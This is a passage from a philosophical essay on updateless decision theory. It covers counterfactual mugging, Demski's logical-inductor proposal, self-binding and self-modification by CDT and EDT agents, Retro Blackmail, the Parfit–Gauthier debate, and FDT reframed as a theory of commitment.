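*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* nevertheless gives an argument for paying in the mathematical version. An AI writes a program that will face Omega in its place. The program will be able to calculate the millionth digit of pi, but the AI can't. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay when Omega asks. Choosing "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so an AI that would take that bet writes a program that pays.

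The program then calculates the digit as easily as we add 2 and 2, sees that it is even, and pays anyway because its maker didn't know. If it refused, it would depart from what its maker wanted, much as an agent that refuses to pay after seeing tails departs from what it would have wanted before the toss. The argument thus requires every later agent, even one that is better at mathematics, to act on an earlier state of ignorance.

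The program can still use mathematics. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) proposes that it should pay in counterfactual mugging but still calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet. The maker's beliefs favour both choices. Suppose a bookmaker pays $100 for naming the right parity. Guessing wins half the time, so it is worth $50, while calculating always wins and is worth the full $100. Calculating is useful here because it helps whichever parity the maker considers possible, but it becomes harmful when the program uses the answer to abandon a deal that its maker wanted it to keep.

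But the result still depends on the maker's ignorance. If the maker had known the digit, it would have written a program that refuses. Two equally capable programs can therefore have reason to answer the same request differently because one program's maker knew less. Critics of UDT can reasonably ask why a program should care what its maker knew.

### Choosing the policy early

Demski's 2017 proposal applies this idea to a single agent that thinks for a long time. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them the longer it runs. An ordinary agent would run the inductor to some late stage n and choose the act that then looks best. Under Demski's proposal the agent does the following:

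1. It runs the inductor to a much earlier stage, f(n).
2. It uses the probabilities from that stage to choose a policy, which can respond to anything the inductor says later.
3. It runs the inductor on to stage n.
4. It does what the policy prescribes for the beliefs it has then.

The agent treats its own later mathematical beliefs as observations. If it can't work out the digit of pi by stage f(n), it still thinks the digit could be even or odd when it chooses the policy, and it decides to pay.

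Suppose n is 1,000,000 and the inductor learns the digit at stage 500. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent chooses its policy at about stage 20 and pays. If f(n) is the square root of n, it chooses at stage 1,000 and refuses.

A slower-growing f therefore lets the agent pay in more cases, but the policy then rests on cruder beliefs. At stage 20 the inductor may not yet assign sensible probabilities to Omega's honesty or to No-mega. Suppose it gives No-mega a probability of ½ until stage 600, when it works out that No-mega is very improbable. An agent that chooses its policy at stage 20 refuses because of No-mega, and one that chooses at stage 1,000 refuses because it knows the digit. There is no stage at which the agent knows that No-mega is improbable but does not yet know the digit. A policy chosen at stage 20 could leave the question of No-mega to later stages, but only if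 the agent is already competent enough to see that this is a good idea.

Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" and says it gives no guidance on how to choose f. He also describes a case that the method fails to solve for any f that keeps growing. A troll blows up a bridge whenever the agent crosses it as a random experiment. Staying put is worth 5, an ordinary crossing 10, and a crossing that the troll interrupts 0. If the agent could prove that crossing is worth 0, it would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would then blow up the bridge, so crossing would indeed be worth 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing is worth 0 without assuming it. The agent therefore stops crossing, although an ordinary crossing would have been safe. Demski presents this as a sketch rather than a checked proof.

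In a comment added years later, Richard Ngo suggested that the agent use an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early stage. Martín Soto replied that adding levels gives more protection against learning too much but also gives more influence to the crudest beliefs. He thinks the general problem is unsolvable, because an agent that has thought hard enough to know exactly which information to act on and which to ignore has already learned what it wanted to ignore. The only alternative is to be lucky enough to start with the right prior.

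Demski replied to Ngo that we should try to respect human intuitions about what to ignore. An agent that ignores too much may give up control to beings we don't think exist, and one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate with others who reason as it does. But people's intuitions differ even about a single coin toss, so intuition is unlikely to settle the choice of prior for everyone.

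## Whether to turn oneself into an agent that follows such policies

Someone can believe that paying Omega after tails is irrational and still wish, before the toss, to be someone who would pay. An agent that learns of the game early enough may be able to change itself, by signing a contract with a penalty for not paying or even by rewriting its own decision procedure. Any step that makes the agent's later self follow a chosen policy is a form of binding.

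Whether an agent should bind itself to pay and whether it should pay are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. The first must also be asked separately for before the toss and after the agent learns the result, and for a CDT agent the answer depends mostly on this timing. Philosophers disagree much more about whether an act is rational because it was rational to become someone who would do it.

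Meacham notes that "binding" could mean having an extra option or extra willpower. Extra willpower doesn't help an agent that follows CDT at every moment, because such an agent refuses to pay after tails however strong its will is. It needs an extra option, something it can do now that determines what happens later.

### Binding before the toss

Suppose a CDT agent hears about Nesov's game the day before the toss and can bind itself to pay on tails. If Omega scans the agent after that and never errs, binding itself causes Omega to predict that it will pay, so the game has an expected value of $4,950. If it doesn't bind itself, it will refuse to pay, Omega will predict this, and the game will be worth nothing. So the agent binds itself, and would pay up to $4,950 for the chance to do so.

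Now suppose Omega scanned the agent last week and will rely on that scan. Let q be the agent's probability that Omega has predicted payment. The two options are worth:

V(bind) = ½ × q × $10,000 − ½ × $100

V(don't bind) = ½ × q × $10,000

Binding is worse by $50 whatever q is, so the agent declines. If it doesn't know when Omega scans, and assigns probability r to the scan coming after the binding, then the expected gain from binding is r × $5,000 − $50. That is positive when r is above 1%, so a CDT agent can have reason to bind itself even if it thinks it is unlikely to influence the prediction.

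An EDT agent may bind itself even after the scan, because doing so can be evidence of what Omega found. It should bind itself if doing so makes it more than one percentage point more confident that Omega predicted it would pay. But binding may be weaker evidence than paying. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubts that a human's decision to program an early AI to act a certain way has the same correlations as the AI's own decision a thousand years later, when it can think with a computer the size of Jupiter.

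LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* warns that self-modification is inherently risky, although AI systems that follow CDT or EDT have an incentive to do it. If a failed attempt to rewrite its decision procedure would cost an agent $1,000,000, the attempt is worthwhile for a single game with Omega only if the chance of failure is below about 0.5%.

### What a CDT agent turns into

Soares and Fallenstein ask what a CDT agent would become if it could rewrite itself freely. In their example, someone is about to copy the agent and have it play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Before the copying, the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because this causes its copy to cooperate as well. If it misses this chance and each can rewrite itself afterwards, neither rewrites itself to cooperate. The agent's goals have not changed, but neither it nor its copy can now influence the other.

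A CDT agent that rewrites itself at time t generally becomes an agent that follows whatever policy would have been best given what it could causally influence at t. Forum writers call this successor "Son-of-CDT". It does well in problems like Newcomb's if they begin after t, but badly if they began earlier. In counterfactual mugging, it pays if the rewritten agent causes Omega's prediction, but refuses if Omega relies on a scan from before the rewrite.

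The successor also judges policies by the beliefs the agent had at t. A comment under *In Defense of Anthropically Updating EDT* describes this kind of self-modification as becoming updateless with respect to the agent's prior at that moment. That prior includes everything the agent has already learned, such as how a coin landed. The comment adds that a selfish agent would have to change its values so that it still cares about money in the heads outcome after seeing tails.

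The table shows what a CDT agent expects to gain by rewriting itself to pay in Nesov's game:

| What the agent knows when it rewrites itself | Omega will scan it later | Omega has already scanned it |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know how the coin will land | +$4,950 | −$50 |
| It knows that the coin landed tails | −$100 | −$100 |

A UDT agent pays in all four cases, so a CDT agent that improves itself by its own standards doesn't become a UDT agent.

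### Retro Blackmail

The top right cell of that table matters if somebody keeps an old copy of the agent's code. Soares and Fallenstein built their Retro Blackmail problem around this weakness. In it, a researcher can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. In the full version, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse all such demands after the researcher has obtained its original code but before he decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows the agent will have this opportunity and uses the original code to predict whether it will take it.

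An agent that takes the opportunity does well, because the researcher works out from the old code that it will, and leaves it alone. But a CDT agent treats the researcher's decision as something it can't influence. If p is its probability that he will blackmail it, its options are worth, in millions of dollars:

V(rewrite) = −150p

V(don't rewrite) = −100p

Not rewriting looks better whenever p is above zero. At p = 0.9, the agent expects to lose $90 million instead of $135 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent certain of being blackmailed would even pay $49 million to prevent the rewrite. The agent would also refuse the rewrite before the researcher obtained the code, since he will study the original program whatever its current version does.

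The agent would reconsider if the researcher might notice the rewrite itself. If he notices it with probability r and then gives up, rewriting is worth −150p × (1 − r), which is better than −100p when r is above one third. In Soares and Fallenstein's story, though, he looks only at the old code.

Barnett agrees that an ordinary CDT agent would turn down the rewrite, but denies that an agent following Barnett's policy-based theory would, because that theory treats the original source code as the policy. He thinks the problem has the same structure as Newcomb's, with the copy in place of the prediction and the blackmailer in place of the opaque box. He finds it incoherent to suppose, as Soares and Fallenstein do, that the agent's choice will show up in its original code while denying that choosing a policy has any influence through that code.

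Soares and Fallenstein have in mind an agent that sets its policy from now on. Barnett's agent instead sets the policy it has had since someone wrote its code, so it avoids the blackmail. But a CDT agent wouldn't turn itself into Barnett's kind of agent, because when it decides whether to rewrite itself, it regards its old code as fixed and expects that a policy of refusing blackmail would lose it money. A programmer who wants an agent to follow Barnett's theory has to build it that way from the start.

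Even then, some blackmail would work. Barnett says the agent has no control over the researcher who wrote its code. If a blackmailer made his prediction by studying that researcher before the code existed, Barnett's agent would have to treat the prediction as fixed, so it would pay.

### Once the coin has landed

A CDT agent that knows the coin landed tails has no reason to bind itself to pay for that toss. Binding itself would lose it $100, and nothing it does now can affect what Omega would have done on heads. An EDT agent has no reason either, since binding itself may be evidence that Omega predicted it would pay, but the agent already knows it can't win the money that Omega would have given it on heads.

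An agent that bound itself earlier will regret it if the coin lands tails. Under Nesov's contract, for example, the agent owes a third party $1,000 if it refuses to pay Omega. After tails, the agent plans to pay Omega $100 to avoid the penalty, so the third party will get nothing. The agent and the third party would both be better off if the agent paid him $50 to tear up the contract. Omega would foresee this deal and predict that the agent will refuse. A contract therefore binds the agent only if the other party won't renegotiate, which may be why the examples so often have the agent rewrite itself instead.

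An agent that expects to meet Omega again has a reason to bind itself after tails, but only to pay on later tosses. It would rather exempt the toss whose result it already knows. It can do this once, when it first binds itself, and Omega will still expect it to pay on later tosses. If it made a new exemption after every tails, Omega would never expect it to pay.

### From a rational disposition to a rational act

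It can therefore be rational, before the toss, to acquire a disposition to pay. David Gauthier held, at least in his earlier work, that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. If so, an agent that was rational to rewrite itself would also be rational to pay Omega. Derek Parfit disagreed. He thought it could be rational to make oneself irrational, but that the resulting acts would still be irrational.

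Parfit's example, which Barnett quotes, is named after Thomas Schelling. An armed man breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens a safe full of gold. Ignoring the threat is dangerous, but so is giving him the gold, because he may then kill the whole family to stop them from giving the police his license plate number. So the owner swallows a drug that briefly makes him extremely irrational. He says that he loves his children and asks the man to kill them, and when the man tortures him, he begs the man to continue. Threats no longer work on the owner, and he is unlikely to write down the plate number, so the man has less reason to kill anyone and can only flee.

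Parfit thinks taking the drug is rational but the owner's behaviour while drugged is irrational. He stipulates that the owner can't merely pretend. Barnett replies that this behaviour is part of the best course of action available to the owner, so a policy-based theory counts it as rational. The behaviour includes letting the robber drive off without noting his number, which a CDT agent would consider a mistake as soon as the robber was out of reach. A policy-based agent still needs the drug because the robber, unlike Omega, can't read its policy and has to see some sign of it.

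Barnett's reply works for the acts that get rid of the robber. But Parfit also mentions a risk that the owner will harm himself or his children before the police arrive. Suppose that, once the robber has gone, the owner punches a window and cuts his hand. He was right to take the drug, and the state it put him in made him punch the window, so by Gauthier's principle the punch was also rational. That is hard to believe, because the punch did nothing to drive the robber away and was just a side effect of the only drug in the house.

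A narrower principle avoids this problem. Under this principle, an act is rational if the disposition behind it was worth acquiring because it made the agent willing to do that very act. Paying Omega meets this condition, since Omega rewards people for being willing to pay. But taking the bomb in MacAskill's case also meets it, so anyone who thinks that act is irrational has to reject the narrower principle too.

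Barnett's gym case gives another reason for caution. Preregistering was rational because it earned a discount, but a woman who probably forgot to preregister shouldn't join as though she had remembered. A binding step can have effects of its own that someone who never took it doesn't get. If Omega rewarded only people who had signed a contract before the toss, an agent that hadn't signed would gain nothing on either result by being willing to pay. Nesov's Omega, however, rewards anyone who would pay, whether or not they signed anything.

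### Whether an inability to bind excuses a theory

Defenders of CDT and EDT can say that there is nothing wrong with refusing Omega, and that the agent's misfortune was being unable to bind itself in time. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, which Meacham discusses, defends standard decision theory in this way.

One of their examples involves Eve and an apple. Satan cuts the apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to her faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking one more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so she is better off taking each piece, whatever she does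 about the others. So if she treats her choices as independent, she takes every piece under both CDT and EDT, and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would stay in Eden and get 99.9% of the apple.

Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that Eve's theory isn't at fault, because rational agents who can't bind themselves are exploited in some situations. Meacham turns this into the Binding Principle, according to which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

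Under this principle, a CDT agent's refusal to pay Omega is no objection to CDT when binding would have influenced the prediction. But the principle doesn't answer the objection if Omega uses an old scan, because the agent would then decline to bind itself even if it could. Meacham makes a similar point about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. A CDT agent can't influence that forecast by binding itself, so it still takes both boxes and ends up poor.

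EDT benefits more than CDT from the principle. In an example of Arntzenius's, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether it will win. Whichever it hears, the Red Sox bet looks better to an EDT agent, because it wins more and loses less. The agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. An EDT agent that could bind itself before hearing any announcements would also bet on the Yankees and so avoid the expected loss. CDT agents that can bind themselves still lose out to the predictor who made her forecast before they were born.

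Meacham nevertheless rejects the Binding Principle. He compares it to a defence of CDT in a case called Death in Damascus. A man must go to either Damascus or Aleppo, and knows that Death, an excellent predictor, is waiting in whichever city she expects him to choose. Once he settles on one city, he has reason to prefer the other. Some defenders of CDT reply that he could choose by tossing a coin whose outcome Death can't foresee, which would give him a 50% chance of surviving. Meacham answers that a man with such a coin faces a different problem. Similarly, telling Eve that she would be fine if she could bind herself is telling her that she would be fine in a different situation.

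Meacham accepts a weaker principle, on which a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But this doesn't help CDT or EDT, because some theories avoid the result without binding. Under his cohesive decision theory, agents do what they would have bound themselves to do, so Eve may stop in time without any special powers.

This seems a good argument against the Binding Principle, but it only removes an excuse that people who think it is correct to refuse Omega after tails never needed. The theories that save Eve can also have counterintuitive results, as in Bomb.

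### Self-modification as the reason for UDT

According to an argument that appeared on LessWrong in 2010, self-modification is the correct justification for UDT. An agent that expected to play Nesov's game tomorrow would want to rewrite itself today so that it would pay. A theory on which agents refuse to pay is therefore unstable, and an AI that started with such a theory would replace it.

Meacham, following Brian Skyrms, calls a theory self-recommending if it ranks the strategies its followers would carry out among the best. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski regards a theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. He studies when agents following versions of UDT would preserve their own properties as they modify themselves, which he calls "tiling".

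However, wanting to bind oneself doesn't always reveal a fault in one's theory. Meacham describes an agent who knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. She would like to bind herself to bet on heads, but only because she expects to forget. He therefore excludes agents who expect to forget things, to want different things later, or to stray from their theory. Even with these agents excluded, CDT and EDT both fail the test in some cases. An EDT agent would want to follow a different theory in transparent Newcomb, and a CDT agent would want to in Eve's position.

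So the instability is real, but it wouldn't turn a CDT agent into a UDT agent, because a CDT agent would refuse some of the changes that UDT requires, as Retro Blackmail showed. An agent can also easily be stable for bad reasons. For example, an agent that cared only about never changing would never rewrite itself.

The argument's limit is even clearer when nobody was ever ignorant of the result. Suppose Omega says that it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone has always known that the sky is blue, so anyone who learns what the coin controlled already knows how it landed. No one has therefore ever been in a position to gain by rewriting themselves to pay. The 2010 argument's author at first accepted that an agent should refuse in this case, but later decided that it should pay here too. If that is right, self-modification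 can't be the whole justification for UDT, because in this case it gives the agent no reason to pay.

### FDT as a theory of commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied suggests that decision theory is about which choices are rational, while work on FDT and UDT is about how we should force our future selves to be irrational. This keeps FDT's recommendations without calling the resulting acts rational, and it agrees with Parfit's view. A CDT follower can accept the proposal and still think that paying Omega is a mistake.

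The proposal rests on a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to precommit to. Schmied compares making this commitment to telling yourself in the evening that you will get up early, and thinks it could become a sense of loyalty to your past self. Someone who had committed thoroughly enough would take the bomb, even while believing that the act made no sense.

Whether the great commitment is good depends on when the agent makes it, which Schmied overlooks in calling it tautologically good. Suppose an agent learned yesterday that a coin landed tails, and will meet Omega tomorrow. Committing last week would have been good, but committing today only loses the agent $100. By its present beliefs, it does better with a narrower commitment that excludes coins whose results it already knows. Schmied could reply that people can't tailor their loyalties so finely. If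 so, the broad commitment may still be worth making, since the expected gain of $4,950 from one game still open makes up for the $100 losses from 49 games already lost.

Other people's commitments matter as well. One reader asked whether they had just bound themselves to demand $9 in every $10 ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it. That commitment is profitable against someone who gives in, but two people who have both made it will never agree on a split.

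Older scans are a problem for CDT's successor, but according to Schmied they are less of a problem for humans, because nobody has predicted us accurately enough to tell whether our earlier selves would make the great commitment or adopt FDT outright. That is plausible for people, but we can't assume the same of a program whose early versions are still on somebody's disk.

Wei Dai objected in the comments that Schmied gives up too much. He thinks the meaning of "rational" is worth fighting over, and he doesn't want to concede that we should make ourselves irrational until we have ruled out a theory on which we can always do what is rational. Schmied answered that rationality might have two parts, one concerned with decisions and the other with commitments. Schmied also doubts that this proposal works, because anyone who tries to justify taking the bomb has to say something about alternate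 realities or about what it means for a choice to determine the past. The proposal is still useful for describing the disagreement, since the two sides can agree on which commitments to make before the toss and disagree about whether keeping them is rational.

### Offers that nobody foresaw

Nesov's agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it can't have bound itself to pay in that particular game. But it might have resolved years earlier to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to. This general resolution can cover the game without mentioning Omega, provided that the agent knew nothing about the result when it made the resolution and that Omega takes the resolution into account when predicting what the agent will do. The agent then has an earlier plan to carry out, so McClennen's case for resolute choice applies.

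The resolution can be worth making even if such offers are very unlikely. If the agent thinks it has a one in a million chance of ever playing Nesov's game, the resolution is worth about half a cent to it, provided that making it doesn't leave the agent worse off in other situations. The resolution doesn't have to be completely firm either. If it would hold with probability h when Omega asks, and Omega correctly foresees whether it will, the game is worth h × $4,950.

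What the resolution requires still depends on the agent's earlier beliefs. If the agent thought No-mega was as likely as Omega, it should refuse. If it had never thought of either, it has to work out what it would have believed about them, and then it faces the same difficulty as Alice when she first thinks of crazy drivers. An agent that makes only a vague promise to be loyal to its past self hasn't settled which past self to consult.

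An agent that didn't resolve in advance to pay can't make up for it by evaluating its dispositions when Omega asks for the money. MacAskill has suggested a version of CDT that evaluates dispositions and rules as well as acts. Schmied points out that this doesn't help in Nesov's game if the agent has already learned how the coin landed. After tails, a disposition to pay has an expected value of −$100, the same as paying.

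So the appeal to a general resolution works only for agents that have made one. A person who first hears about Omega after the coin lands tails, and has made no such resolution, could resolve to pay now, but this would cost him $100 and earn him nothing. To justify paying, he would have to say that he should act as he *would* have resolved to act. That is the rule of cohesive decision theory, and it doesn't follow from the fact that others were wise to bind themselves in advance.
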